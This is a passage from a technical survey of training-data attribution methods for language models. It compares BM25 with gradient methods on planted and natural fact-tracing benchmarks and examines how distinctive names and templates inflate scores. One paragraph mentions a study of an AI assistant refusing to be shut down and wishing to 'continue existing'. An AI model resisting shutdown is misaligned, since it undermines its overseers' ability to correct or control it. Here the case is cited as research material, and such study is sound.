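For normalised gradients and a simple random projection to d dimensions, the typical error in the similarity is about 1/√d. Chang and colleagues used d = 65,536, which gives an error of about 0.004. Across the 365 million passages to be ranked, the largest error would be around 0.025 if the errors are independent and normally distributed. A name that adds 0.3 to a short document's similarity would stand out clearly, but if a name adds only 0.01 to a long document's, irrelevant passages could score higher by chance. These figures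 are rough because Chang and colleagues' projection has more structure than a simple random one.

Projection also limits what a later curvature correction can do. A vector with 65,536 entries can't have a separate direction for each of several million names. Chang and colleagues found that larger projections gave better rankings. The improvement had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions for their two smaller models, but not for their 8-billion-parameter model. They attribute the need for so many dimensions to the difficulty of compressing facts about many entities. At 65,536 dimensions, the vectors for their web corpus already took up 87 terabytes.

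### Tokens the model already predicts

A gradient also depends on how well the model has learned the text. During training, the model's error on a token is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. Softmax calculates that probability from the token scores z:

p = exp(z of the correct token) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Substituting this into the loss gives

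loss = −(z of the correct token) + log(sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

If the model gives the correct token probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is −(1 − p). The derivative with respect to any other token's score is that token's own probability. These other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so each is 1 − p times the token's share of the remaining probability. Every score's derivative therefore contains the factor 1 − p. Since the loss depends on the parameters only through the scores, the same factor multiplies the gradient of every parameter.

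Suppose a fine-tuned model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 after "Tavrin Quelsober was born in". The factor 1 − p is then 0.01. If the model gave an unrelated word in the same document a probability of 0.2, the factor for that word is 0.8, so it has 80 times as much weight in the document's gradient as the word that states the fact. Yu and colleagues point out that cross-entropy can hide the evidence for a fact because the model has learned it. They found that their rankings improved greatly with the loss −log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the factor.

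The factor comes from the token being predicted, not from the tokens before it. The name's input row gets its gradient from later predictions, so that gradient shrinks if the model has memorised what comes after the name. The name may still be hard to predict where it first appears, and that prediction can produce a large gradient. But the model doesn't have to predict the name in the query, so much of this gradient may have no counterpart in the query's gradient. If gradients are normalised to unit length, the unmatched part could even lower the document's score.

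When the answer is a single token, the factor on the query side makes no difference, because it multiplies every document's score by the same amount. Averaging the factor over a whole document also removes most of its effect. TRAK, another gradient method, multiplies each document's score by one minus the average token probability. Chang and colleagues found that this number ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 and barely affected the results.

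The same factor gives invented facts an advantage unrelated to rare names. If a model already knows a natural fact before the test, the documents that state it produce little gradient on the answer. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. An invented fact starts with a probability close to zero, so a method such as TracIn can use checkpoints saved while the model was still learning the fact.

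### What experiments found about word overlap

Before 2022, most researchers who applied gradient methods to large language models used only the last layer, to save computation. Yeh and colleagues argued that this was a poor choice because all examples use the last layer in similar ways. When gradients are similar across examples, they are a poor guide to which example mattered. In a small news classifier, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two examples was 0.23 in the last layer and 0.035 in the first.

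They tested the word-embedding score by removing the examples it ranked highest, retraining the model and measuring how far the model's score for the correct class fell. For comparison, they replaced the gradient similarity with a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight, as BM25 does, and kept a term for the error on each example.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Toxic comments | News topics | Logical inference |
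|---|---|---|---|
| Word-embedding gradients, ten strongest positions per text | −0.099 | −0.174 | −0.198 |
| Weighted word overlap | −0.067 | −0.090 | −0.004 |
| Last-layer gradients | −0.013 | −0.021 | +0.006 |

Weighted word overlap produced about two thirds of the effect of embedding gradients on toxic comments and about half on news topics. It produced almost none of the effect on logical inference, where a single "not" can reverse the right label. So shared words explained much of the gradient score's success on the first two tasks, while the context carried by the gradients mattered a great deal on the third.

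Yeh and colleagues also restricted the search to the 5,000 of the 50,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment. The embedding score still beat last-layer gradients, with a fall of 0.018 against 0.006. It did so by comparing gradients on tokens that almost all texts contain, such as the markers for the start and end of the input, and it lost its advantage without those tokens.

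These tests used classifiers and ordinary words, so they don't show how much an invented name helps in fact tracing. But because they involved retraining, they show that a score built on shared tokens can find examples that affect the model. A match on a planted name with its own row could also find such an example, because training on Quelsober's document changes that row and the model uses it to answer the query. The match would then correctly explain how the model learned the fact, but we would learn little from it about Curie, whose row changes with each of the 5,000 documents that mention her.

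Later in 2022, Akyürek and colleagues compared layers on fact tracing and found that TracIn worked best when it used only the embedding layer. They didn't attribute this to matching words alone, since the gradient reaches the embeddings through the whole network and so carries information about context. They tested real facts from Wikipedia, using three samples of 200 queries, and even the best layer did worse than BM25. The result supports the idea that shared tokens help gradient methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rare names.

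Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that the importance of overlap may depend on model size. They examined a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of tokens with the conversation but were at best loosely related to it in topic. One was a news article about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few tokens with the conversation but were closer to it in theme. They included a scene from a novel in which a computer called Hal is about to lose its human crew.

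This comparison concerns a phrase made of common words, and the search left out the embedding layers and most of the training data. The result may differ for facts about named people, because a passage stating such a fact usually has to name the person. When Grosse and colleagues asked about the first president of the United States, one of the influential passages for the 52-billion-parameter model was about President George Washington's Thanksgiving proclamations and repeated his name several times.

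They also tried a search that needed less computation, in which a variant of BM25 first picked 10,000 candidate passages for each query and the gradient method ranked only those. They warn that this misses influential passages that share few words with the query. In a test built this way, a planted name would help BM25 shortlist the source and might then also help the gradient method rank it near the top.

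## How templates and model-written documents add shared wording

A planted document may share many words with the query besides the invented name. This happens when a researcher writes both from one template, and it can happen when a language model writes the query from the document. How much the shared wording helps a tracing method depends on which other documents contain the same words.

### Three effects of a template

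Suppose a researcher uses the template "The birthplace of [name] is [city]" for 500 planted documents in a corpus of one million. The query is "What is the birthplace of Tavrin Quelsober?" As in the earlier example, ten documents mention Quelsober, and one mention adds 4.6 to the BM25 score of a document of average length. The word "birthplace" occurs in 2,000 documents, including the 500 planted ones. Its IDF is 6.2, so one occurrence adds 2.5 to the score of such a document.

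| Sentence in the document | Points for "Quelsober" | Points for "birthplace" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, from the template: "The birthplace of Tavrin Quelsober is Warsaw." | 4.6 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Source, reworded: "Warsaw is the native city of Tavrin Quelsober." | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Another planted fact: "The birthplace of Ilse Brandova is Prague." | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Distractor: "Tavrin Quelsober married in Prague, the birthplace of his wife." | 4.6 | 2.5 | 7.1 |

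When the query and the source share a template, the source scores higher. Here the template adds 2.5, which ranks the source above other pages that mention Quelsober once but don't contain "birthplace". The reworded source only ties with those pages.

A template shared by all the planted facts doesn't help a search distinguish between them, because it adds the same 2.5 to the score of each of the 500 documents. It does help separate them from ordinary text. A search for "birthplace" alone would cut the million documents to 2,000, a quarter of them planted. If the researcher ranks only the 500 planted documents, this benefit disappears, because every one contains "birthplace" and the word's IDF falls almost to zero.

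A template shared with distractors misleads BM25. The distractor about Quelsober's wife scores as high as the templated source and 2.5 higher than the reworded one. A test with reworded sources and templated distractors could therefore make BM25 look worse than it would on ordinary text. It could look better than that in a test with templated sources and no distractors. Yu and colleagues include a version of one task with distractors that share words with the queries.

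*FORMBENCH* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026), a patent search benchmark, shows how much such distractors can matter. It uses passages from US patents on formulations such as coatings, cosmetics and adhesives, and each query has one right passage in a pool of about a million. The main score, nDCG@10, gives a query 1 if that passage ranks first, 0.63 if it ranks second, 0.29 if it ranks tenth and 0 if it ranks lower. BM25 averaged 0.467 when the other passages were random patent passages, and 0.375 when they came from the same branch of chemistry as the right one and so shared more of the query's vocabulary.

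As the Alloy Digital example showed, BM25 can also give a high rank to a passage that contradicts a claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared scientific claims with passages that supported or refuted them. They divided the number of words shared by a claim and a passage by the number of different words in the two together. The result was almost the same for supporting passages (0.064) and refuting ones (0.055).

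### How two fictional datasets were made

Many researchers now have a language model write the planted documents. This avoids repeating a single fixed sentence, but the prompts can still introduce repeated wording. Two groups have published enough of their prompts to check for this. They studied how models memorise text and learn facts and did not test a tracing method, so any effect on tracing has to be inferred from the wording.

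Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented entities. For each passage, they prompted GPT-4 to use a Wikipedia description of something real as a template for a much longer text, replacing the people, countries and other named entities with invented ones. One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by two politicians, Zorgon and Calidus. GPT-4 also wrote nine paraphrases of each passage so that the researchers could compare training on varied wording with training on repeated copies.

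They tested each passage with 15 sentences whose endings the model had to supply. Five were copied exactly from the passage, and five paraphrased those sentences but kept the same endings. The last five were meant to combine information from several sentences, and they instructed GPT-4 to avoid the passage's wording in these as far as possible.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, wanted documents that looked more like ordinary web pages. They used a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and worked in stages:

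1. GPT-4o wrote 100 short descriptions of fictional events. Each prompt supplied a year and some random words to make the events more varied, and told the model to avoid science fiction.
2. It expanded each description into a fact sheet with invented people, places, dates and explanations.
3. It turned each fact sheet into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.
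4. It wrote five questions about each document, with both the document and the fact sheet in its prompt.

This produced 1,500 documents and 7,500 questions. GPT-4o then tried to answer each question without the document. The researchers dropped the questions it got right, along with exact duplicates, and used the remaining 3,036 in their experiments.

The personal names in this dataset, such as William Linton, Thomas Bright and Lila Sorvino, are much less distinctive than "Quelsober". The prompt, as published, told GPT-4o to make up names but didn't require them to be unique. At least one first name recurs. Another answer is "Dr. Lila Harrington", so a search for "Lila" would find documents about more than one person. The invented things often have rarer names, such as the "Ring of Silence Protocol".

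### Repeated names, facts and styles

Planted documents can repeat a name more often than ordinary prose does. For their dataset, Chang, Park and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to begin and end every sentence with a named entity and to avoid pronouns where possible. GPT-4 didn't follow the prompt perfectly, but the published Mars passage contains the phrase "Zorgon-Calidus government" nine times in 20 sentences and never refers to either man as "he".

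The repetition seems to come from these instructions more than from a general habit of the model. The paraphrase prompt required only clear and concise text with the same meaning. The combined name "Zorgon-Calidus" appears four times in the published paraphrase's 13 sentences and ten times in the original's 20. This is only one example, and the researchers didn't compare their passages with human-written articles.

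Under the BM25 formula, a word that appears nine times in a document of average length adds 0.86 of its IDF to the document's score, while a word that appears once adds 0.40. Repeating a name can therefore roughly double its contribution, which matters when several documents mention the same person. It also avoids the problem of short passages that refer to their subject only as "he".

Paraphrasing can also break a match by accident. The published Mars passage has a garbled character code in place of the dash in "Zorgon-Calidus", while the paraphrase has an ordinary hyphen. A BM25 program that splits text only at spaces would treat the two forms as different words.

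Both datasets also restate facts in several documents by design. A Mars passage and its nine paraphrases give ten versions of the same information. In FictionalQA, GPT-4o wrote all 15 documents about an event from one fact sheet. Two of its questions, one based on a corporate manual and the other on an encyclopedia entry, have the same answer, "Lake Ypsilon". Anyone building a tracing test on this dataset would have to check which of the 15 documents state the answer, since the document used to write the question may not be the only source. Neither group measured how often a single document repeats a fact, so the prompts don't show that model-written documents repeat facts more than ordinary ones.

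Model-written documents don't have to share one style. The Mars passage reads like an encyclopedia article, as its Wikipedia template suggests, but FictionalQA uses five styles. Li and colleagues used only encyclopedia articles but varied the subjects so that no single template would dominate.

### What different fictional documents have in common

Varying the style doesn't remove everything that documents from one model share. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found it hard to get varied text from GPT-4o, and many of its questions were duplicates. They also compared groups of documents about different events, dividing the number of words two groups had in common by the number of distinct words in the two groups combined. The result ranged from 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the groups, but for named entities it was only 0.02 to 0.07, so the documents shared much more of their general vocabulary than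 of their names. Any two large collections of English text have many words in common, so without the same measurement on human-written pages, it's unclear whether this overlap was unusual.

Their training experiment gives better evidence that the documents had something in common. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about two thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text, and then gave it multiple-choice questions about all the events:

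| Questions about | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9 | 45.3 |
| Events left out of training | 30.5 | 43.4 |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about as on events it had. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that it mostly learned general patterns in the fictional text, with perhaps a small contribution from individual facts. Simple word overlap didn't explain which questions about the omitted events it learned to answer. Some of the gain came from a flaw in the test. The odd phrase "Western and Eastern" was an answer choice in almost a third of the questions, and the model often chose it before training and rejected it afterwards.

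This is similar to the template shared by all planted facts, but it affects the model as well as the search. If training on any of the fictional documents improves an answer, the document that states the fact may be only partly responsible for the improvement. A planted test would still give a full score to a method that finds this document, and a lower score to a gradient method that also ranks other fictional documents highly, even if those documents helped the model.

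### Questions that reuse the document's words

Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoided fill-in-the-blank templates, but GPT-4o had access to the document when it wrote each question, so it could reuse the document's phrases. Their prompt also favoured answers that appear as a short span of the document. For 64% of the questions the Llama model got wrong before training, the answer appeared verbatim in the source document.

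Questions whose answers appeared verbatim in the source documents were probably just easier in this test. For events in the training documents, the model learned to answer 35% of these questions, compared with 12% of the others. The figures were almost the same, at 32% and 12%, for events left out of training, whose source documents the model never saw, so the gap doesn't show that exact wording helps a model learn a fact. If questions with verbatim answers are also easier to trace, a test that keeps only the facts a model can answer will tend to keep facts with more shared wording.

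Even an instruction to avoid shared wording may not remove it. In one Mars test sentence that GPT-4 wrote under that instruction, the new government "rapidly expedited the transitory phase of the Martian democratic system". The passage describes the democratic system of Mars "entering a transitory phase" and picking up speed under the same government. The test sentence repeats the name and the words "government", "transitory", "phase", "democratic" and "system". It was also meant to combine information from several parts of the passage, but it closely paraphrases one part.

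Chang, Park and colleagues inserted the passages into the training data of OLMo, an open language model, and tracked the probability it gave to the missing endings. That probability rose most for the copied sentences, less for the paraphrased ones and least for those meant to combine information. The difference between copied and paraphrased sentences almost disappeared when the training used a different paraphrase each time instead of repeating the same passage. A test that uses one template for both documents and queries may therefore partly measure how well a method traces a memorised sentence. This is a legitimate thing to test, but it differs from tracing a fact the model can state in other words.

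### What happens to BM25 when the query changes

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of shared wording using real facts. They took 100 random queries from Akyürek and colleagues' Wikipedia data and built one pool of 10,000 training sentences, with all the true sources and a random selection of others. They ran BM25 on this pool, reworded the queries with an open-source paraphrasing program, and ran it again.

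| Queries | Precision@1 | Recall@1 | Precision@10 | Recall@10 | Precision@25 | Recall@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrased | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Recall@1 is low in both rows because most facts have many sources. Precision fell by between 22% and 27% at each cut-off. The documents stayed the same, so the new queries must have caused the fall, but not necessarily through changes to the wording around the names. Chen and colleagues don't report how many words changed, whether the names survived or whether the paraphrases kept their meaning. Their BM25 program split text at spaces, so even a comma after a name could have prevented a match.

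Venugopal and colleagues ran a larger test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had written their queries from the patent passages, so some shared vocabulary was to be expected. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,500 of the queries over up to three rounds, then searched the pool of similar patents with each version. They measured overlap as the share of a query's vocabulary that also appeared in the right passage, weighting each word by its IDF. Rewriting reduced the overlap from 0.687 to 0.264.

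The table compares nDCG@10 scores for BM25 and two versions of the embedding model Qwen3, one as released and one trained further on queries from the same benchmark.

| Queries | BM25 | Qwen3, as released | Qwen3, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3765 | 0.2381 | 0.4149 |
| Rewritten once | 0.2937 | 0.2203 | 0.3721 |
| Rewritten until overlap was at most 75% of its original value | 0.1348 | 0.1550 | 0.2665 |
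| Rewritten until overlap was at most 50% of its original value | 0.0853 | 0.1229 | 0.2161 |

Rewriting the queries lowered BM25's score by 77% overall, and lowered the scores of six neural configurations (three embedding models, each before and after further training) by 43% to 52%. Another model, from OpenAI, scored close to zero even on the original queries. Venugopal and colleagues attribute the loss common to the six neural configurations to the general effect of rewriting, and BM25's additional loss to its reliance on exact words. They haven't yet had the rewritten queries independently checked for meaning, so some queries may have lost information. The embedding models may also depend partly on shared words, so some of the common loss may come from lower word overlap.

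The later rounds also disadvantaged BM25, because GPT-4o kept rewriting until the IDF-weighted overlap was low enough, and BM25 calculates its scores from much the same quantity. The single rewrite is a fairer comparison because it had no overlap target. It reduced BM25's score by 22% and the six neural scores by 7% to 10%. BM25 was still more sensitive to wording, but by a smaller margin than the final figures suggest.

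Because IDF gives rare words the most weight, a large fall in this kind of overlap probably requires changes to technical terms as well as ordinary phrasing. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of rare names and templates. It also tests document search, where the goal is to find a passage containing some information, so it doesn't measure how well a method finds the passage that taught a language model a fact.

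Comparing queries that already differ in overlap avoids the loss of meaning that rewriting can cause. When Venugopal and colleagues divided the original queries into four groups by overlap, BM25 scored 0.192 in the lowest group and 0.508 in the highest. Goo and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions about research papers for which people had marked the supporting passages. BM25 ranked the right passage first 88% of the time for the half of the answers with more shared vocabulary, but only 31% of the time for the quarter with the least. Gemma, a language model asked to pick the passage itself, had a smaller drop, from 88% to 53%. A planted test with templated queries is likely to resemble the high-overlap cases.

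### When the query and the source have different gaps

Gradient methods can also depend on how a test presents a fact, even when the words are the same. In Akyürek and colleagues' data, each training sentence has a gap in place of either the subject or the object, and the gradient comes from predicting the missing words. Suppose the query is "Tavrin Quelsober was born in ___" and the training sentence is "___ was born in Warsaw". The query's gradient comes from predicting the city and the training sentence's from predicting the name, so the two gradients may have little in common, although both examples express the same fact. The benchmark counts a training sentence that states the fact as a true source wherever its gap is.

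Chen and colleagues found that TracIn missed true sources whose question and answer differed from the query's in this way. It also favoured sentences with the same missing word as the query, as Akyürek and colleagues had found. For a query about the Comptroller of Maryland, with "Maryland" missing, its top result was a true source about an election for that office, and its second was a list of US states where something is found, also with "Maryland" missing. Across the 100 queries, TracIn's top result was a true source 19% of the time, compared with 83% for BM25.

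Chen and colleagues reached this explanation by looking at individual failures. They didn't move the gap within otherwise identical sentences and measure the change, so it's unclear how much of TracIn's poor result the gap explains. The difference in scores remains with newer models. Jiao and colleagues adapted the same data for left-to-right models. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found an MRR of 0.68 for BM25 and 0.35 for the best gradient method. With a Llama model of similar size, the figures were 0.80 and 0.32.

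A planted test that uses one template and always hides the same part of the fact would avoid this mismatch, which could make gradient methods look better than they would on varied text. Left-to-right models normally learn to predict every word of a document, so the position of a single gap matters less for them, but word order still matters. In Chang, Park and colleagues' dataset, the instruction to begin and end sentences with named entities encourages sentences that put the subject first and a possible answer last. Their test sentences also leave the model to supply the ending. If researchers used these passages to test tracing, the matching order would probably help gradient methods even where a paraphrase had changed most of the words in between.

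## Scores on invented and natural facts compared

A direct way to see whether invented facts change the scores is to run the same tracing methods on invented and real facts, as Akyürek and colleagues did in 2022 with a benchmark called FTRACE. FTRACE-TREx contains real facts from Wikipedia, and FTRACE-Synth contains invented facts about numbered entities. BM25 scored higher on the invented facts than on the real ones, but it beat the other methods only on the real ones.

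### The same methods on both kinds of fact

For each half, the researchers fine-tuned mT5-base, a 580-million-parameter language model already trained on a web corpus containing all of Wikipedia. The training examples were sentences with one or more entities missing, about 1.56 million for the natural half and 3.19 million for the invented half. Each invented example states two facts, because Wikipedia sentences often state several. The invented half has 37 relations, each with two wordings, such as "was born in" and "'s birth place is".

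They then tested facts that the model seemed to have learned during fine-tuning, meaning that the right answer was not among its top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterwards. They averaged the scores over three samples of 200 such queries for natural facts and two samples of 200 for invented ones. The tables below give MRR multiplied by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

| Method | Natural facts, MRR | Invented facts, MRR | Invented facts, Precision@10 (%) |
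|---|---|---|---|
| Any example with the query's answer | 14.50 | 36.47 | 30.43 |
| BM25 | 77.55 | 87.69 | 52.02 |
| TracIn, fine-tuned model | 48.56 | 100.00 | 99.50 |
| TracIn, pretrained model | 62.38 | – | – |
| Embeddings, fine-tuned model | 64.29 | 99.58 | 97.12 |
| Embeddings, pretrained model | 60.59 | – | – |
| TracIn plus embeddings, fine-tuned model | 58.52 | 100.00 | 98.07 |
| TracIn plus embeddings, pretrained model | 67.66 | – | – |

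The first row shows a control that gives the same score to every example whose missing word is the query's answer and ignores everything else. The dashes appear because the pretrained model had learned none of the invented facts, so there was nothing to trace.

On natural facts, BM25 scored about 10 points higher than the best combination of neural methods. On invented facts, BM25 scored 10 points higher than it had on natural facts, but TracIn scored 51 points higher than it had with the fine-tuned model on natural facts, so BM25 fell behind TracIn.

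BM25's lead on natural facts is more certain than its loss on invented ones. TracIn and the embedding method ranked only the small pools described earlier, so their scores are upper bounds on what they would get on the full training set. BM25's MRR would be the same on the full set, because each pool includes its top 100 results. Any method that loses to BM25 on the pools would therefore also lose on the full set, but one that wins on the pools might not.

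Chang and colleagues measured how much a small pool can help. They ran TRAK, another gradient method, on natural facts and got an MRR of 40.1 with pools like these, but only 0.1 when TRAK had to rank all 19.6 million sentences in their collection. They attribute most of the failure to the kind of gradient TRAK uses and to its lack of normalisation. TracIn used normalised gradients in FTRACE, so its score would probably not fall as far. But it could still drop well below perfect, and a loss of 13 points would put TracIn behind BM25.

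### Why BM25's gain doesn't measure inflation

BM25 scores ten points higher on the half of FTRACE with invented names, but that gap may not reflect the effect of the names alone. The two halves differ in several other ways, any of which could raise or lower the score.

In the first row, matching the answer alone scores 14.50 on natural facts and 36.47 on invented ones, so the invented test is easier even for a method that ignores the subject's name and the wording of the relation. The make-up of the pools probably explains much of this difference. Every pool has 100 random examples with the right answer, so a random choice among all the examples with that answer is more likely to be correct when more true sources have it.

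The number of sources also affects BM25's scores. Natural queries average 83 sources and invented ones 62, but this gap may overstate the natural half's advantage, because a few well-known natural facts can have very many sources and raise the average, while the invented facts all have about the same number. The natural queries in the table probably have fewer than 83, because facts the model learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many sources as those it learned in fine-tuning.

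MRR depends only on the best-ranked source, so a method has more chances to score well on a fact with many sources. Suppose each source has an independent 5% chance of sharing enough words with the query to come first. The chance that at least one does is 96% with 62 sources and 23% with five. BM25 could therefore score very differently on two datasets with equally distinctive names if one has more sources per fact.

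A third difference is saturation, meaning that the gradient is weak on facts the model has already learned. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that saturation lowered TracIn's scores on natural facts, since mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia. Saturation can't explain BM25's gain, because BM25 doesn't use the model, and it fits only some of the results for the neural methods.

For facts learned in fine-tuning, TracIn scored higher with pretraining checkpoints (62.38) than with fine-tuning ones (48.56). Fine-tuning checkpoints gave the better ranking for facts learned in pretraining (64.18, against 54.45 with pretraining checkpoints). If saturation were the main problem, TracIn should have worked best with checkpoints from the period when the model learned the fact.

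Vanishing gradients also can't explain why the embedding method's score rose from 64.29 on natural facts to 99.58 on invented ones, because that method uses no gradients. Something else must have made the invented half easier for it. The sentences are short and follow a small set of templates, and two aliases of one entity may consist of the same tokens. Either could help a neural method recognise a source, and FTRACE doesn't separate their effects.

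FTRACE-Synth is also an unusual planted dataset because its designers varied the names and wordings to reduce lexical overlap. Most planted documents use one distinctive name throughout. Even if the two halves matched in every other respect, comparing them would show how BM25 performs after researchers have tried to weaken the shortcut, not how much it gains from the shortcut at full strength.

### How well four aliases hide a name

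BM25 treated each entity's four names as unrelated words, yet its MRR stayed high. A simple calculation suggests why.

BM25's query includes the answer, so it contains one alias of the subject and one of the object. If each source picks its two aliases at random and independently, the chance that both match the query is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. Among 62 sources, about four would match both names, and the chance that none does is (15/16)⁶², or about 2%.

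A source that contains both of the query's aliases nearly always ranks first, even if it uses the other wording for the relation, because unrelated examples rarely contain both. Each of the 3.19 million examples contains four names and there are 20,000 aliases, so each alias occurs in about 640 examples. The expected number of unrelated examples that contain both aliases by chance is only about 0.1.

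The other 58 or so sources affect precision but not MRR. After the full matches, the rest of BM25's top ten are examples that contain only one of the two aliases, and many of those state some other fact about the entity. If four of the ten are full matches, the other six need to include just over one true source on average to give the measured Precision@10 of 52%. TracIn's was 99.5%, so the aliases seem to have hurt BM25 much more than is reflected in its MRR.

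This calculation is an illustration, and its assumptions are open to doubt. The stated figure of 62 sources per query may be wrong. TracIn's Precision@10 of 99.50% and Recall@10 of 8.02% imply about 124. Similarly, if 3.19 million examples each contain two of 50,000 distinct facts, each fact has about 128 sources on average.

The sources may also not be independent. The search results that Akyürek and colleagues print include the same sentence more than once, with the same aliases but different names missing. If every sentence comes in four versions, one for each name that can be removed from its two facts, there are only a quarter as many independent choices of alias as sources.

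| Assumption | Independent choices | Expected number that match both names | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 sources, all independent | 62 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 124 sources, all independent | 124 | 7.8 | 0.03% |
| 62 sources, four versions of each sentence | about 16 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 124 sources, four versions of each sentence | 31 | 1.9 | 14% |

Punctuation could reduce matches further. The BM25 program split text only at spaces, and the printed examples include names with "'s" at the end or a label such as "1:" at the front. Unless the code removes these, "entity-3193's" doesn't match "entity-3193". Akyürek and colleagues mention removing only the markers for missing words.

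Under all four sets of assumptions, BM25 would find a full match for most queries. A test designer could rule out full matches by writing the queries with an alias that never appears in the training documents. The model would then have to work out that "entity-IV" and "entity-4" refer to the same thing, which would make the queries harder to answer and the facts harder to trace.

### How the natural half favours word matching

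The natural half of FTRACE isn't a neutral standard, because the way its creators chose the sources and queries also helps BM25.

The sources come from *T-REx* (2018), a dataset that pairs facts from Wikidata with sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). T-REx contains 11 million pairings from 3.09 million abstracts. According to Akyürek and colleagues, it marks where the subject and object appear in each sentence.

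A sentence therefore counts as a source only if it contains text that refers to both entities. A reader who knows that Freta Street is in Warsaw could learn Curie's birthplace from "Curie came into the world in a flat on Freta Street", but the sentence has no mention of Warsaw for T-REx to mark. If a tracing method returned that sentence, the benchmark would count it as a mistake. Sources that are hard to find by matching words are more likely to be missing from the answer key.

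The strength of this bias depends partly on whether T-REx links pronouns to names. If it does, sentences like "She was born in Warsaw" can count as sources, and BM25 can match them only on "born" and "Warsaw". If T-REx required the subject's name, it would leave out all such sentences. One FTRACE training example reads "He was educated in ___ and at the Quaker Leighton Park School", with "London" missing. The subject of that fact is most likely "He", so the labels probably include at least some pronouns.

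A sentence can mention both entities without stating the fact. For the query "Mishal Husain works for ___", whose answer is the BBC, all three methods ranked the same sentence first. That sentence describes a BBC series on which Husain took over from a colleague as word pronouncer. The benchmark counts it as a source, although it only implies that she worked for the BBC. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the partly automatic labels may contain errors. Chang and colleagues, who also used T-REx, found common nouns labeled as names in some of its facts, including one that places something called "City" in Finland.

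The queries come from LAMA, a collection of test sentences that uses a template to express each fact. The template gives BM25 more words to match, although this doesn't always help. BM25's third result for the Husain query began "He now works for the BBC", which contains the template's phrase and the answer but is about a man. TracIn's second and third results were instead about a physicist called Tasneem Zehra Husain and a man called Abdul Aziz bin Haji Husain, who share only a surname with the journalist.

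BM25's 77.55 is therefore a score on real facts whose sources a program could recognise by their entities. The score might be lower on facts whose sources people had identified by reading. The gap between BM25's scores on natural and invented facts would then be wider than ten points, but FTRACE doesn't measure how much wider.

### Sentences that state a fact and sentences that change the answer

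MRR in FTRACE rewards a method for finding sentences that state the fact, but gradient methods look for examples that affected the model's answer.

Chang and colleagues measured both, using 5,415 queries about real facts and a model with 8 billion parameters. Their gradient method, TrackStar, combines normalised gradients with the curvature weighting described earlier, estimated partly on the queries. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They repeated this for each of a method's top ten passages and averaged the results.

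They did this with both the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in T-REx and the 365 million passages in C4, the web corpus the model had trained on.

| Passages chosen by | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | Change in probability | MRR, C4 | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59.2 | +0.41% | 68.7 | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a separate text encoder | 62.0 | +0.31% | 63.6 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 36.5 | +0.90% | 33.8 | +2.11% |
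| The T-REx labels | 100 | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the answer in both collections. Part of the difference on Wikipedia sentences could be because the average fact had only 2.5 labelled sources, so most of BM25's ten passages couldn't be true sources. But the labelled sources alone raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's passages.

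The influence measure suits gradient methods, because a gradient product estimates what one training step will do. Even so, a gradient product without normalisation raised the probability by only 0.04% in C4, far less than BM25 did.

Another problem is that the extra step comes after training has finished, when the model may have already learned the facts in a passage. If the model learned Curie's birthplace from a passage early in training, using that passage again at the end could have almost no effect. A small change therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from the passage the first time.

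The C4 labels came from a second model's judgements, so a source didn't need to have its entities marked in T-REx. BM25 still had the highest MRR, so the way T-REx chooses sources can't be the only reason for BM25's lead. However, the queries still came from templates that the researchers wrote by hand for 97 relations.

Some of TrackStar's passages could plausibly have influenced the answer without stating it. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which might lead a model to answer Dutch. Other passages look like plain errors. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics. Both kinds of passage therefore contribute to TrackStar's low MRR.

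TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and length of training. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact. If they are right, results from FTRACE's 580-million-parameter model may exaggerate how much the two kinds of passage differ in a large model.

A model can guess van Sheltema's language from his birthplace, but FTRACE-Synth links its entities at random, so knowing one fact about entity-3300 gives no clue to another. For an invented fact, fewer examples can therefore influence the answer without stating the fact. This could raise a gradient method's score on invented facts even if the method made no use of rare names or repeated wording.

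### Removing the sources and retraining

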